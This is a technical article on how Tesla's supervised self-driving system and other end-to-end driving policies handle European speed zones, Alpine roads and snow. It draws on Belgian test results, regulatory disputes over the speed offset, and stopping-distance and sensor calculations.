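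Remembering the sign doesn't help if the car was parked inside the zone overnight and hasn't passed the sign that day. An up-to-date map still gives the limit. Brussels made 30 km/h the default across the region in 2021, so older maps would have the wrong limit for many streets. Using both the remembered sign and a map covers more cases, but the system then needs a rule for when they disagree. Tesla's system uses cameras and map data to determine the limit, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

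Some American roads pose the same problem. New York City has a default limit of 25 mph on streets without a sign. Limits that depend on the time of day are also difficult, because the sign looks the same at noon and at night. In the Australian account from the University of Queensland, the drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at school zones and other time-restricted limits. Once, the car slowed to the school-zone limit in the evening, when it no longer applied.

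### The Belgian test

Belgium approved Tesla's system in June 2026, the month after tests began there. Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads* reported that a shortened test period was considered enough to assess how Belgian roads and rules differ from Dutch ones.

A few weeks later, the Belgian non-profit group Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, ran its own test. Its testers drove about 400 km between the afternoon of 20 July and the morning of 22 July, concentrating on 30 km/h zones in the Brussels region, home zones and cycle streets. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), published on 24 September, summarizes the results but does not name the software version or the individual streets.

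The car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches and averaged 44 km/h where it did. Avto-magazin.si's *Teslin FSD dobiva dovoljenja po Evropi, belgijski test pa razkriva nevarne težave* (2026) gave 44 km/h as the average for all the stretches, which can't be right. If the car averaged no more than 30 km/h on the other 45%, the overall average was at most about 38 km/h. The excess is still serious because, with the reaction time and braking assumed above, a car needs 21 metres to stop from 44 km/h, nearly twice as far as from 30 km/h.

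Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* gives further results:

| Where the car drove | Limit | Stretches or cases with speeding | Average speed when speeding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 km/h zones, all traffic | 30 km/h | 55% | 44 km/h |
| 30 km/h zones, free-flowing traffic | 30 km/h | 59% | about 46 km/h |
| Home zones | 20 km/h | 42% | 26 km/h |

In many of the zones, the car detected the sign correctly and displayed 30 km/h. A few seconds later, without passing another sign, it displayed 50 km/h and adjusted its speed to match. The driver saw a wrong limit on about 90% of the Brussels stretches. A conventional sign-recognition system in a Citroën C3 displayed the correct limit throughout the same stretches, so the signs were readable.

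The car displayed a wrong limit much more often than it exceeded the real one. Other traffic explains only part of the difference, because even in free-flowing traffic the car exceeded the limit on only 59% of stretches. Perhaps some streets were too short or too narrow for 50 km/h, or the policy had learned to drive slowly on such streets, in which case it sometimes chose a suitable speed despite the displayed limit.

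On cycle streets, the car never recognised the 30 km/h limit and repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, so the tester had to intervene. Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists on these streets. The Netherlands has similar-looking cycle streets, but Dutch law has no such general ban. This is a concept shift between neighbouring countries, and Dutch tests would not reveal it.

Johanna.be also found that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. That fits the distinction between the two kinds of shift, since a pedestrian about to cross looks much the same everywhere and calls for the same response, while a cycle street has its own rule. The test was short and the group has a cause to promote, so the percentages are best treated as rough, but the basic finding doesn't depend much on them. The group has published video clips of the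 car speeding in 30 km/h zones and trying to overtake a cyclist.

The authorities did not dispute the findings in detail. According to Avto-magazin.si, RDW confirmed that it had received the report and would include the findings in its monitoring, but said that an assessment needs a wider range of data. In The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), a spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry called the product "a learning system" that adapts over time and emphasised that the driver remains fully responsible. Tesla did not comment on the test, but in a study released earlier in September it had said that cars using the system do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. A car that matches the traffic can still break the limit, and matching the traffic can't explain speeding on a clear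 road.

### Three causes of speeding

A car with the system switched on may exceed the speed limit because it misread a sign, because its map is wrong, or because the driver set a "speed offset", which lets the car exceed the detected limit by a percentage. If the car misreads a sign, the display shows the wrong limit as the car passes that sign. A wrong map entry produces the same error on the same street on every drive until someone corrects the map. With an offset, the display can show the correct limit while the car drives above it.

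In Brussels, the testers had switched off the offset. The car had also read many of the signs correctly before the display changed to 50 km/h, which suggests a fault at a later step in those cases. An old limit in the map may have replaced the one from the sign, or the system may have treated the zone sign as an ordinary speed limit sign and returned to the usual 50 km/h for Belgian towns. Testers could distinguish these causes by entering the same street from several directions and starting some drives inside the zone. The wrong limit would appear on every route if the map were at fault, but would depend on the route if the system had mishandled the sign.

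The speeds also count against the offset as the explanation. If *L* is the limit the system has detected and *q* the offset, the highest permitted setting is (1 + *q*)*L*. In a 30 km/h zone this gives:

| Limit that the system uses | No offset | 10% offset | 50% offset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 km/h (correct) | 30 km/h | 33 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 50 km/h (wrong) | 50 km/h | 55 km/h | 75 km/h |

In free-flowing traffic, the speeding car averaged about 46 km/h. Even with the largest offset, the correct limit would allow only 45 km/h, so a limit of 50 km/h with no offset fits the data better.

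In Europe, the system also has a "Contextual Max Speed" setting, which adapts the car's speed to other traffic. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, lists this as one of the ways the system departs from current European legislation. The setting is unlikely to be the main cause of the speeding in Brussels, because the car sped slightly more often when it had no vehicle ahead to follow.

### The dispute over the speed offset

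Until autumn 2026, European drivers could set the offset as high as 50% above the detected limit, so they could choose 150 km/h where the system detected a limit of 100 km/h. In Finland, the speed was also capped at the motorway maximum of 120 km/h, according to Just Auto's *Finland may approve Tesla FSD*. American drivers instead choose from modes such as Chill, Hurry and Mad Max, some of which also exceed the limit.

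In a letter of 30 April 2026, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the EU committee voting on Tesla's system reject it unless Tesla removed the function that lets it exceed speed limits. The agency argued that letting automated systems systematically exceed limits would undermine the law and the safety benefits that automation should bring. Reuters obtained the letter through a freedom of information request, and Claims Journal carried its report. A separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, represents Sweden on the committee. It had raised concerns with Tesla and RDW but was still working out Sweden's position when Reuters reported in June.

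Officials in Estonia and Denmark considered the driver responsible for obeying the limit. That is reasonable for a setting the driver chooses knowingly, as with ordinary cruise control, which also lets a driver select an illegal speed. Sweden argues that a human who speeds makes that decision on each road, while an offset applies one decision to every road the car drives on. The Danish and Estonian view is weaker where the display shows a wrong limit, because the driver is still responsible but the system has given them a reason to think the speed is legal.

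According to CNA's *Musk welcomes German backing for Tesla driver assistance tech*, German transport minister Steffen Bilger announced on 6 October that Germany and Tesla had agreed on a compromise of at most 10% over the speed limit, which Germany would support in the European approval process. RDW has since approved the change. According to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, the offset also returns to zero each time the car starts, and some other speed functions are now off by default. The highest setting in a correctly detected 30 km/h zone has fallen from 45 to 33 km/h.

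The compromise answers part of Sweden's objection, but the agency had asked for the function to be removed, and 33 km/h is still over a 30 km/h limit. TechCentral.ie reports that France had said by late November that it would not authorise the system as it stood. The compromise does even less about the failure in Brussels. If the system applies a 50 km/h limit in a 30 km/h zone, the car can still drive at 50 km/h with no offset, and at 55 km/h with a 10% offset.

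### The same errors on American roads

An error in Brussels is evidence of poor generalisation only if the system makes it less often on comparable US roads. If the system also exceeded the limit on half of similar streets in Boston, the Belgian result would show a general weakness in handling speed limits. The right comparison would use the same software, settings and types of street in both places, but nobody has published one.

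The largest public record of traffic violations by driving systems on US roads comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In October 2025 it opened investigation PE25012, covering about 2.9 million cars, into whether Tesla's system responds properly to signals, signs and lane markings. The opening summary listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and 23 injuries. The allegations include driving through red lights, entering the oncoming lane, going straight on from a turn-only lane and breaking the rules at railway crossings.

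Complaints to the regulator had risen from 44 to 62 by 3 December, when NHTSA (2025) wrote to Tesla. The letter also listed 14 crash reports that manufacturers must file under a standing order, and 4 media reports. Some of these items may describe the same event. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, describes a rise from 58 incidents to 62 complaints, but the 58 included 14 reports from other sources as well as the 44 complaints.

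These reports make it harder to blame unfamiliar roads for similar mistakes in Europe. If a car enters the wrong side of a road in Lyon, the unfamiliar French road may be the cause, but cars have allegedly done the same in America on roads like those the system was trained on. The reports don't establish how often this happens, because drivers complain about a small and unknown share of incidents and the summary gives no mileage. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with the system engaged, which are needed to calculate a rate. It also asked, for each crash, whether the system perceived the signs and markings correctly and whether what it perceived conflicted with the map data. The same information from Brussels would show why the display changed to 50.

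Tesla had until 23 February 2026 to reply. In March, Electrek described the traffic-violation investigation, PE25012, as still open. NHTSA had just upgraded a separate investigation, into crashes in poor visibility. In October, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) still listed the traffic-violation investigation among the regulator's actions and mentioned no recall or other outcome.

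PE25012 does not list speeding among the violations, so it is of little use as a comparison here. The petition in the UA.News report is more relevant because it alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA (2026) opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. The file contains four reports, three from social media, and no crashes. The robotaxis use an automated system without a supervising driver, so even a confirmed fault might not apply to the version that owners use. Still, the allegation concerns limits that apply only at certain times. Such limits also caused trouble in Australia, so Tesla's difficulty with them may not be specific to Europe.

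American cities have no close equivalent of the cycle streets that also bans overtaking cyclists, so there is no US rate to compare with. A policy that has learned to pass slow cyclists when there is room, as it should on most American streets, can be expected to try to overtake on cycle streets too.

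## Alpine roads: gradients, bends and short sight lines

An Alpine pass is difficult for a camera-based policy mostly because the shape of the road hides oncoming traffic until it is close and leaves little room for steering errors. There are fewer signs and pedestrians than on a street in Brussels.

### Hairpins, crests and edges

In a tight bend, the road ahead moves sideways out of the front camera's view. If the bend has radius *R*, a point *s* metres further along the road lies at an angle of *s*/(2*R*) radians from straight ahead. In a hairpin with a radius of 10 metres, a camera that covers 25 degrees to either side shows only the next 9 metres of road, and one that covers 60 degrees shows 21 metres. Tesla's side cameras cover more of the bend, but the network has to piece the road together from several images, and rock on the inside of the bend still blocks the view from every camera.

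At a crest, the view also depends on the height of the object beyond it. *Design Guidelines for Horizontal Sightline Offsets*, a manual for American highway agencies, contains a formula for the length of a crest that gives drivers enough warning. Solved for the sight distance *S*, it becomes

*S* = √(100*L*/*A*) × (√(2*h*₁) + √(2*h*₂))

where *L* is the length of the crest, *A* the change in gradient in percentage points, *h*₁ the height of the eye or camera and *h*₂ the height of the object. This version holds when *S* is shorter than *L*. Take a 60-metre crest between an 8% climb and an 8% descent, and a camera 1.4 metres above the road. The rear lights of a stopped car, 60 cm up, come into view at about 54 metres, but a fallen rock 15 cm high does so only at about 43 metres.

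The edges of the road differ too. Slovenske novice's *Od strahu vam bo ritnici vleklo skupaj* describes the road up Mangart, a mountain in Slovenia, as having a rock wall on one side and a precipice on the other. In the image, the wall is a solid object, but the drop is only a place where the asphalt stops and a distant valley begins. Training that minimizes the distance to the human's path gives the same penalty for driving 30 cm too close to the wall as to the drop, although the first error might break a mirror and the second might send the car over the edge. Developers can correct this by giving errors towards a drop more weight.

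### The safe speed in a blind bend

Picture a bend with a rock wall on the inside. The car's path has radius *R*, and the wall stands *m* metres inside it. The straight line from the car to the furthest visible point on the path just touches the wall. If *φ* is half the angle between those two points, measured at the centre of the bend, then cos *φ* = (*R* − *m*)/*R*. The road between them is 2*Rφ* long, so

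*S* = 2*R* arccos(1 − *m*/*R*)

with the angle in radians. The textbook *Essentials of Transportation Engineering* gives the same formula in degrees. It works only for bends longer than *S*, as the Texas transport department points out in TxDOT's *4.7.9 Sight Distance on Horizontal Curves*.

With *R* = 60 m and *m* = 3 m, 1 − *m*/*R* is 0.95 and its arccosine is 0.3176, so the sight distance is 120 × 0.3176, or about 38 metres.

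If the road has a single lane for both directions, an oncoming car needs part of that distance to stop. The Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verkehrsregelnverordnung* (1962), the Swiss federal ordinance on traffic rules, requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see, and within half of it where passing is difficult. Each car in this bend therefore has 19 metres to stop.

A car travelling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, covers *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. Setting this equal to *S*/2 and solving for *v* gives

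*v* = *a*(√(*t*² + *S*/*a*) − *t*)

For a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², *S*/*a* is 7.62, so *v* is 5 × (√8.62 − 1) = 9.7 m/s, or about 35 km/h.

On a 10% descent, gravity pulls the car forward at 0.98 m/s², so a brake force that would slow it at 5 m/s² on a level road slows it at only 4.02 m/s². On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2 (the ratio of the greatest grip force to the weight on the tyres), the tyres can provide at most 1.95 m/s² of deceleration on this slope. Gravity cancels half of that, leaving about 1 m/s².

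| Road | Deceleration (m/s²) | Highest safe speed (km/h) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Level, dry | 5.00 | 35 |
| 10% descent, dry, same brake force | 4.02 | 32 |
| Level, snow | 1.96 | 25 |
| 10% descent, snow | 0.98 | 19 |

The last figure is slightly too high, because steering through the bend also uses some of the grip. The safe speed also depends heavily on the distance to the wall. If the wall is 1.5 metres from the car's path instead of 3, it falls from 35 to 27 km/h on the level, dry road. If the road has two full lanes, the car needs to stop only for obstacles in its own lane, and 55 km/h is safe.

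The maximum safe speed is also lower when a human supervisor has to step in. If the system fails to brake and the human needs two seconds to notice and react, the human can stop the car in time only if it enters the level, dry bend at 25 km/h or less.

### Whether a policy would learn this speed

A policy that copies human drivers will learn to take this bend at 35 km/h only if they do, and many drive faster. At 45 km/h the sideways acceleration is 2.6 m/s², brisk but tolerable, so the driver feels no need to slow down. The general speed limit outside Swiss towns is 80 km/h in good conditions, so it doesn't require drivers to slow down either.

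The faster speed, 45 km/h, rarely has consequences. On a quiet road where a car comes the other way every five minutes, two cars at that speed would meet within a given 60-metre blind stretch on about 3% of passes. In the other 97% of recordings, the human takes the bend at 45 km/h without incident. But if two cars at that speed first see each other when they are 38 metres apart, each travels 12.5 metres before it starts braking. With no room to pass, they collide while each is still doing 34 km/h.

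Drivers must rely on more than what they can see in the bend, because crashes would otherwise be far more common. They may have looked down at the road from the hairpin above, noticed headlights on the rock at night, or left themselves a strip of verge to escape onto. TRB, the US research board behind the sight-line guidelines, notes that the link between stopping sight distance and crashes has been hard to quantify because it is "highly situational". So the calculation gives a speed at which two careful drivers can always stop, but it doesn't show how much risk they take by exceeding it.

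Those extra cues create a problem for imitation. A driver who has just seen that the road below is clear can reasonably take the next bend at 45 km/h. A policy that copies the speed but ignores the earlier glimpse would take the bend at 45 km/h whether or not the road was clear. This is a form of causal confusion, and the policy would still score well in a test on recorded drives. Interventions may not reveal the problem either, because a supervising driver who normally takes the bend at 45 km/h has no reason to brake when the system does the same.

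Developers can correct this in closed-loop training by putting an oncoming car behind one simulated bend in ten, far more often than a driver would meet one on a quiet pass. Since the images don't show which bends conceal a car, the policy can avoid collisions only by slowing wherever the view is short. Developers could also calculate the visible distance and cap the speed directly. Slowing from 45 to 35 km/h adds only about 1.4 seconds over the 60-metre stretch. But the half-distance rule protects the car only if the other driver also keeps to it. An oncoming car at 50 km/h needs 33 of the 38 metres to stop, so the system's car could be going no faster than 13 km/h to stop in the remaining 5.

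### Tunnels and satellite positioning

In sunshine, the road inside a tunnel is far darker than the rock around the entrance. A camera that sets its exposure for the rock shows the opening as a black patch, and at the exit the whole scene outside can appear white in the image. If the exposure takes half a second to adjust, a car at 80 km/h covers 11 metres in that time. Cameras that combine several exposures in one image reduce the effect, and a policy can use information from earlier frames. However, an unlit cyclist just inside the entrance may not be visible in any frame.

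Rock walls block some satellite signals and reflect others, and tunnels block them all. This should affect the route more than the steering in Tesla's system, since the car uses GPS to know where to go, according to alVolante's *Abbiamo provato la nuova guida assistita Tesla in Italia* (2026). But two legs of a hairpin road may be only 15 metres apart on the map, so a 20-metre error can place the car on the wrong leg, where the next bend goes the other way. In a tunnel, the car has to estimate its position from its own motion. An error of 2% of the distance travelled would add up to 100 metres after five kilometres, which is enough to miss a turning just beyond the exit.

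Drivers may also have to take over at national borders. In Slovenske novice's *Avtonomna vožnja pod nadzorom*, a Slovenian driver who tried Tesla's system reported that near the border the car warned him that the system did not work in the neighbouring country and told him to take over. The border between Italy, which now allows the system, and France, which doesn't, is inside the Mont Blanc Tunnel, so a driver would do well to take over before entering.

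### Long descents

A two-tonne car descending 1,000 metres has to get rid of up to 5.4 kWh of energy. An electric car normally recovers much of this by using its motor as a generator, but a full battery can't accept the charge and a very cold one accepts it only slowly. After charging overnight at a mountain hotel, a car can have a battery that is both full and very cold. The friction brakes then have to absorb the energy. If none of the heat escaped, 5.4 kWh would warm 40 kg of iron brake discs by about 1,000°C. Air cools them on the way down, but hot brakes can lose force. With half the usual braking force on the dry 10% descent, the safe speed in the blind bend would fall from 32 to 22 km/h.

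A human driver may notice overheating brakes from a soft pedal or a burning smell, but camera images show neither. The driving policy therefore needs brake temperature and battery charge as inputs, or another part of the car's software has to limit the speed.

### Who has to reverse

Where two vehicles can't pass each other on a mountain road, the Swiss ordinance lays down an order:

| Vehicles that meet | Which one gives way |
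|---|---|
| Two cars on a steep or mountain road | The descending car reverses, unless the other is near a passing place |
| Two cars on another narrow road | The car nearer a passing place reverses |
| A car and a heavy vehicle, such as a bus | The car |
| A lorry and a coach | The lorry |
| A vehicle with a trailer and one without | The vehicle without a trailer |

A policy needs more than the first row. A car climbing a pass has priority over a descending car, but it has to reverse downhill if it meets a descending bus. Drivers may reverse only at walking pace and never in a tunnel. The policy therefore has to wait outside a single-lane tunnel when another vehicle is already coming through.

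On Swiss mountain post roads, which carry scheduled buses over many passes, other drivers must also follow the bus driver's signals and instructions where passing or overtaking is difficult. A wave from the bus driver can therefore be binding, whereas on most roads it is only a courtesy. The buses sound a three-tone horn from Rossini's *William Tell* overture, especially before blind corners, according to *POST BUSES (or POSTAUTO)*. A policy that receives only images, motion and a route gets no information from the horn, although the supervising driver does.

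Some of this would be familiar to a policy trained in America. California's Vehicle Code also requires the descending driver to give way on a grade too narrow for two vehicles, and to back up if necessary. The rule that drivers must obey a post-bus driver's signals is a clearer case of concept shift.

### Mountain roads in American data

The United States also has roads with Alpine conditions. In Colorado, US 550 runs beside long drops between Silverton and Ouray, with few guardrails, and Interstate 70 has a high tunnel, long, steep descents and winter snow. In California's Santa Monica Mountains, an owner's Tesla running FSD v14.2.1 completed a road with hairpins and about 30 curves at the first attempt, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.2.1 conquers ‘The Snake’ highway in California*. This is an enthusiast site's account of one supervised drive, but it confirms that American owners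 use the system on such roads.

Road design may make a larger difference than scenery. Where a wall or slope restricts the view, Texas engineers choose the radius of a bend so that drivers can stop within the distance they can see. TxDOT's example is a bend designed for 50 mph (80 km/h), with a radius of 1,150 feet and 20 feet of clear space on the inside. By the formula above, drivers there can see about 130 metres ahead, more than three times as far as in the 60-metre bend. On roads built to this standard, a policy can copy normal human speeds and still be able to stop. Copying them becomes dangerous on an old single-lane pass that was not designed for cars. American data include some such roads, but it is unknown how many are in Tesla's training set.

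### Independent tests

The most informative independent test found so far took place in Colorado. DeMattia's *Can Tesla FSD Take You Up The Steepest Dirt Road In America* describes how the YouTube channel The Fast Lane EV took a Model 3 up Lick Skillet Road, a mile of dirt with blind corners, an average gradient of 14.2% and a maximum of 18%. The testers kept their second vehicle behind the Tesla so that the Tesla had nothing to follow. The road had no lane markings, but the car stayed on the correct side throughout, even when other vehicles came round the corners. It remained behind two cyclists until the testers took over to pass them. It also failed to recognise a pedestrian near the cyclists until the last second, although the pedestrian was not in its path.

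The drive was uphill, where gravity helps slow the car, so a successful climb is weak evidence about the descent. With the brake force from the calculation above, a car on a 14.2% gradient could take the 60-metre bend at about 38 km/h uphill but only 31 km/h downhill.

There is little evidence from the Alps themselves beyond clips from owners and companies. Jan Skočaj, a Slovenian owner, posted the most striking one in September 2026. NDTV's *Tesla Autonomous Driving Navigates Hill Traffic; User Says 'Real-World AI'* (2026) describes the car meeting a Citroën on a single-lane section of the Mangart road, reversing to a wider spot, waiting and then driving on, with no visible input from the driver. The clip suggests that the system can sometimes reverse for oncoming traffic, but not how often it succeeds, because outsiders don't know how many attempts went unposted. NDTV also doesn't say whether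 the car was climbing or descending, so it is unclear from the account which driver should have reversed.

Few Alpine countries have been open to such tests. TuttoTech's *Tesla Assisted Driving in Italia* (2026) lists twelve EU members that allow the system, of which only Slovenia and Italy include part of the Alps, and Italy joined in November. The first Italian press drives were in and around Milan, where TuttoTech drove for an hour and a half and il Giornale's *Nel traffico di Milano senza le mani sul volante* reports on about ten kilometres. Tesla's fixed-route tests were also in cities. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the Dutch authority's tests covered "a broad variety of road types", but does not specifically mention mountain roads. Tesla's snowy mountain video of 7 October, discussed in Lautier's *Tesla roule sous la neige en FSD, mais l'Europe attend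 décembre*, is promotional material.

Wayve's Alpine evidence is also self-reported. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes supervised drives through hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps and from Milan to Stuttgart, with a model not adapted to the region. It does not give the number of interventions on the mountain sections. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the 90 cities on the tour but does not identify them, so it is unclear whether the Swiss hairpin drives were zero-shot.

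An independent tester could measure the sight distance at each blind bend on an empty pass and record the speed at which the system enters the bend, both uphill and downhill. Any speed above the calculated limit would reveal the fault, even if no car came the other way.

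## Snow and snowstorms: lost markings, blocked cameras and low grip

Snow hides the markings, kerbs and signs that show where the road goes. Falling flakes and ice or dirt on the lenses degrade the camera images. Snow also reduces grip, so the car takes longer to stop and may slide in a bend.

These problems often occur separately. On a sunny morning after a storm, the cameras may produce clear images of a road with almost no grip. When wet snow falls on a salted motorway, the images are poor but the tyres may grip well. On a ploughed forest road, the markings are hidden, yet the lenses stay clean and the packed snow gives low but fairly even grip. Success in one of these situations is therefore weak evidence about the others. If a car follows a snow-covered street at 25 km/h, the policy has coped with hidden markings, but the car needs so little grip at that speed that the drive hardly tests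 how it handles ice.

### Finding the road

Snow makes roads narrower. On a road 7 metres wide, two cars that each measure 2.1 metres across the mirrors can pass with gaps of 93 centimetres between them and on either side. If ploughs leave a bank 80 centimetres wide along each edge, each gap shrinks to 40 centimetres.

Snow can also change where a car should drive on the road. On quiet roads, traffic often wears three ruts into the snow rather than four, and drivers in both directions share the middle one until they meet. A policy that keeps strictly to its own half, as it should in summer, puts the right-hand wheels into the deep snow at the edge, which can drag the car towards the bank. Following the ruts is usually better, but they can lead into a driveway where earlier cars left the road.

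Wind can plaster signs and traffic lights with snow. A stop sign is still recognisable from its eight-sided outline, but round speed limit signs all look alike once the numbers are covered. LED traffic lights may stay covered because they give off too little heat to melt the snow. A map still supplies the speed limit and the number of lanes, but it can't show which part of the road the car is on if satellite positioning is off by two or three metres.

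Much of this is familiar in North America. The US Federal Highway Administration estimates that over 70% of American roads are in regions that get more than 13 centimetres of snow in an average year, and most of Canada gets far more. Snow therefore tests a system more on rare conditions than on foreign ones. If, hypothetically, a fleet drove 2% of its distance on snow, it would record 20 million snowy miles in every billion. Very few of those miles would be in the worst conditions, partly because many people stay at home in a blizzard.

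Some European winter conditions still differ from those in US driving data. Nordic road crews leave packed snow on many minor roads for weeks, and many drivers there use studded tyres, which grip ice better than the all-season tyres common in America. A policy that copied those drivers' speeds would drive too fast in a car without studs, and the cameras can't show which tyres the car has.

### How cameras, lidar and radar degrade

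Falling snow scatters light, so distant objects lose contrast. If *C*₀ is an object's contrast from close up, its contrast at distance *d* is roughly

*C* = *C*₀e^(−*βd*)

where *β* depends on how thick the snow is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, so *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 150 metres, *β* is 0.02 per metre. A car 50 metres ahead then keeps 37% of its contrast, and one 100 metres ahead keeps 14%.

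Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but the light must pass through the falling snow twice. In the same snowfall, only about 14% of the usual signal returns from 50 metres and 2% from 100 metres. Flakes close to the sensor also reflect the laser and produce false points. Software can remove many of these because flakes don't form solid surfaces, but it may also remove real points.

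Automotive radar uses wavelengths of about 4 millimetres, thousands of times longer than those of light. Dry snow barely weakens the signal, wet snow weakens it more, and a layer of slush on the sensor's cover can block it.

| Sensor | In falling snow | With ice or slush on it | Main use in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Loses contrast with distance; nearby flakes hide parts of the image | Blurs or loses the image | Signs, lights, ruts and road edges |
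| Lidar | Loses range; flakes produce false points | Loses most or all points | Shapes and distances, also at night |
| Radar | Loses little range in dry snow, more in wet | Loses range or stops working | Distance and speed of vehicles ahead |

Radar can detect a slow lorry that snow hides from the cameras, but it can't read signs and locates the road's edge only roughly. Adding radar to a camera-based car would reduce the risk of hitting the vehicle in front, but it wouldn't make it safe to drive at normal speed in a whiteout.

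Dirt on the lens causes different errors from snow in the air. A thin film of road salt may hardly matter in the shade, but it spreads light across the whole image when the car turns towards a low sun. Wipers clear the windscreen in front of the forward cameras, but side and rear cameras usually have no wipers. Extra cameras help when one lens is dirty, but much less in a snowstorm, which affects all of them at once.

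### Estimating grip

Human drivers judge grip partly by how the car feels. A car can do something similar by measuring wheel slip, which is the difference between the speed of the car and the speed at which its tyres roll. If the car travels at *v* and the tyre's surface turns at *v*ₜ, the slip during braking is

*λ* = (*v* − *v*ₜ)/*v*

The trouble is that gentle braking produces nearly the same slip on snow as on dry asphalt. Engineers often describe this with the brush model, which treats the tread as a row of flexible bristles. It gives the braking force as a fraction *f* of the weight on the tyre:

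*f* = *μ*[1 − (1 − *kλ*/(3*μ*))³]

Here *μ* is the friction coefficient and *k* the stiffness of the tread. For a tyre with *k* = 30, the model gives these values:

| Braking | Slip on dry asphalt (*μ* = 0.8) | Slip on snow (*μ* = 0.2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gentle, 0.5 m/s² | 0.17% | 0.19% |
| Moderate, 1.5 m/s² | 0.55% | 0.76% |
| Just below the limit on snow, 1.9 m/s² | 0.71% | 1.37% |

Wear that takes 3 millimetres off a tyre's radius changes the measured wheel speed by about 1%, far more than the difference in the first two rows. Software can correct for wear because wear is gradual, but a difference of 0.02 percentage points would still be very hard to measure on a bumpy road. The difference becomes obvious only when the car has used nearly all the available grip, and at 2 m/s² the tyres on snow are already sliding.

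Slip also describes only the surface under the tyres, so a measurement on clear asphalt gives no warning of ice on a bridge ahead. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second and can reach that ice within seconds of the measurement.

The temperature and the look of the road can give an earlier estimate of grip. Ice is unlikely at 8°C and quite possible at 1°C, although the road may be colder than the air, especially on a bridge. Packed snow is easy to recognise in an image, but clear ice on asphalt can look just like a wet road. When a car slips, some carmakers, including Volvo, send a warning to other cars nearby. A car can also test the grip by braking briefly when nobody is behind it, as careful human drivers do.

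A policy trained by imitation may not adjust its speed to the grip of the road. It copies the speeds of drivers who could feel the road through the steering wheel and who may have slowed down because the car slid at the previous junction. If the policy doesn't receive slip or temperature as an input, it can learn only the caution that was prompted by something visible in the images. It would then tend to slow down on white roads but drive at normal speed on clear ice.

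### Anti-lock brakes and stability control

All new cars in the US and the EU have had safety systems between the policy and the tyres for over a decade. One of these, the anti-lock braking system, monitors the speed of each wheel. When a wheel slows much faster than the car could, it is about to lock, so the system releases and reapplies that brake many times a second. This keeps the wheel turning, so the driver or the policy can still steer. Anti-lock brakes can't create grip, and in loose snow they can lengthen the stopping distance, because a locked wheel pushes up a wedge of snow that helps to slow the car.

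Stability control compares how fast the car is turning with how fast it should be turning, given its speed and the angle of the front wheels. If the rear slides outwards, the system typically brakes the outer front wheel, which turns the car back. If the front slides wide, it typically brakes the inner rear wheel. It can also reduce the motor's power.

When a car wobbles on ice and smoothly straightens, stability control may have made most of the correction, as it would have for a human driver or ordinary cruise control. The policy may also have helped, perhaps by steering into the slide, but viewers can't tell from a video shot inside the car how much each contributed. Testers would need a log of the steering commands, the brake pressure at each wheel and the moments when stability control was active. They could then repeat the manoeuvre at the same speed with a simple controller that only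 follows a fixed path, and compare the results.

The policy contributes more earlier, when it chooses a speed. At speed *v*, the tightest bend that a car can take on a level road has a radius of *v*²/(*μg*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *μ* = 0.2 and a speed of 50 km/h, that is 98 metres. If the road bends more tightly, the car runs wide, and stability control cannot prevent it. In a bend with a radius of 60 metres, the car would have to slow to 39 km/h. A policy that drives well on snow therefore seldom triggers stability control, and a dramatic recovery may be a sign that it entered the bend too fast.

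### Research tests with synthetic snow

Most recent tests of end-to-end policies in snow add artificial snow to clear-weather recordings. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested several published policies on nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. They used an image library to add snow at the highest of five severity levels. The policies planned three seconds ahead in this open-loop test, and the collision rate is the percentage of plans that would have hit another road user.

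They also tried a remedy called test-time adaptation, in which the policy adjusts some of its own parameters during the drive. For five policies, the results were:

| Policy | Path error, clear | In snow | In snow, adapted | Collisions, clear | In snow | In snow, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 7.69 m | 6.54 m | 1.61% | 6.58% | 3.43% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 1.18 m | 1.13 m | 0.29% | 0.97% | 0.84% |
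| DistillDrive | 0.58 m | 0.97 m | 0.87 m | 0.07% | 0.44% | 0.42% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 1.03 m | 0.94 m | 0.08% | 0.40% | 0.37% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m | 0.64 m | 0.64 m | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.46% |

All five policies collided at least 2.9 times as often in snow. CoIRL-AD's collision rate nearly tripled while its path error hardly changed, so a policy can stay close to the human's path on average and still collide more often. On average, snow worsened performance more than fog or changes in brightness did. UniAD's collision rate, for example, was 0.97% in snow and 0.32% in fog.

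The adaptation relies on two signals, which are how confident the network is about the objects it detects and whether the car is now where the network would have predicted from the previous image. The method changes about 30,000 of UniAD's 132 million parameters and takes about 47 milliseconds per image. Averaged over six policies, it recovered 26% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 20% of the increase in collisions. On real ice, the second signal could be misleading. If the car slid wide of its planned path, the prediction would be wrong because the tyres lost grip, but the method would adjust the part of the network that processes images.

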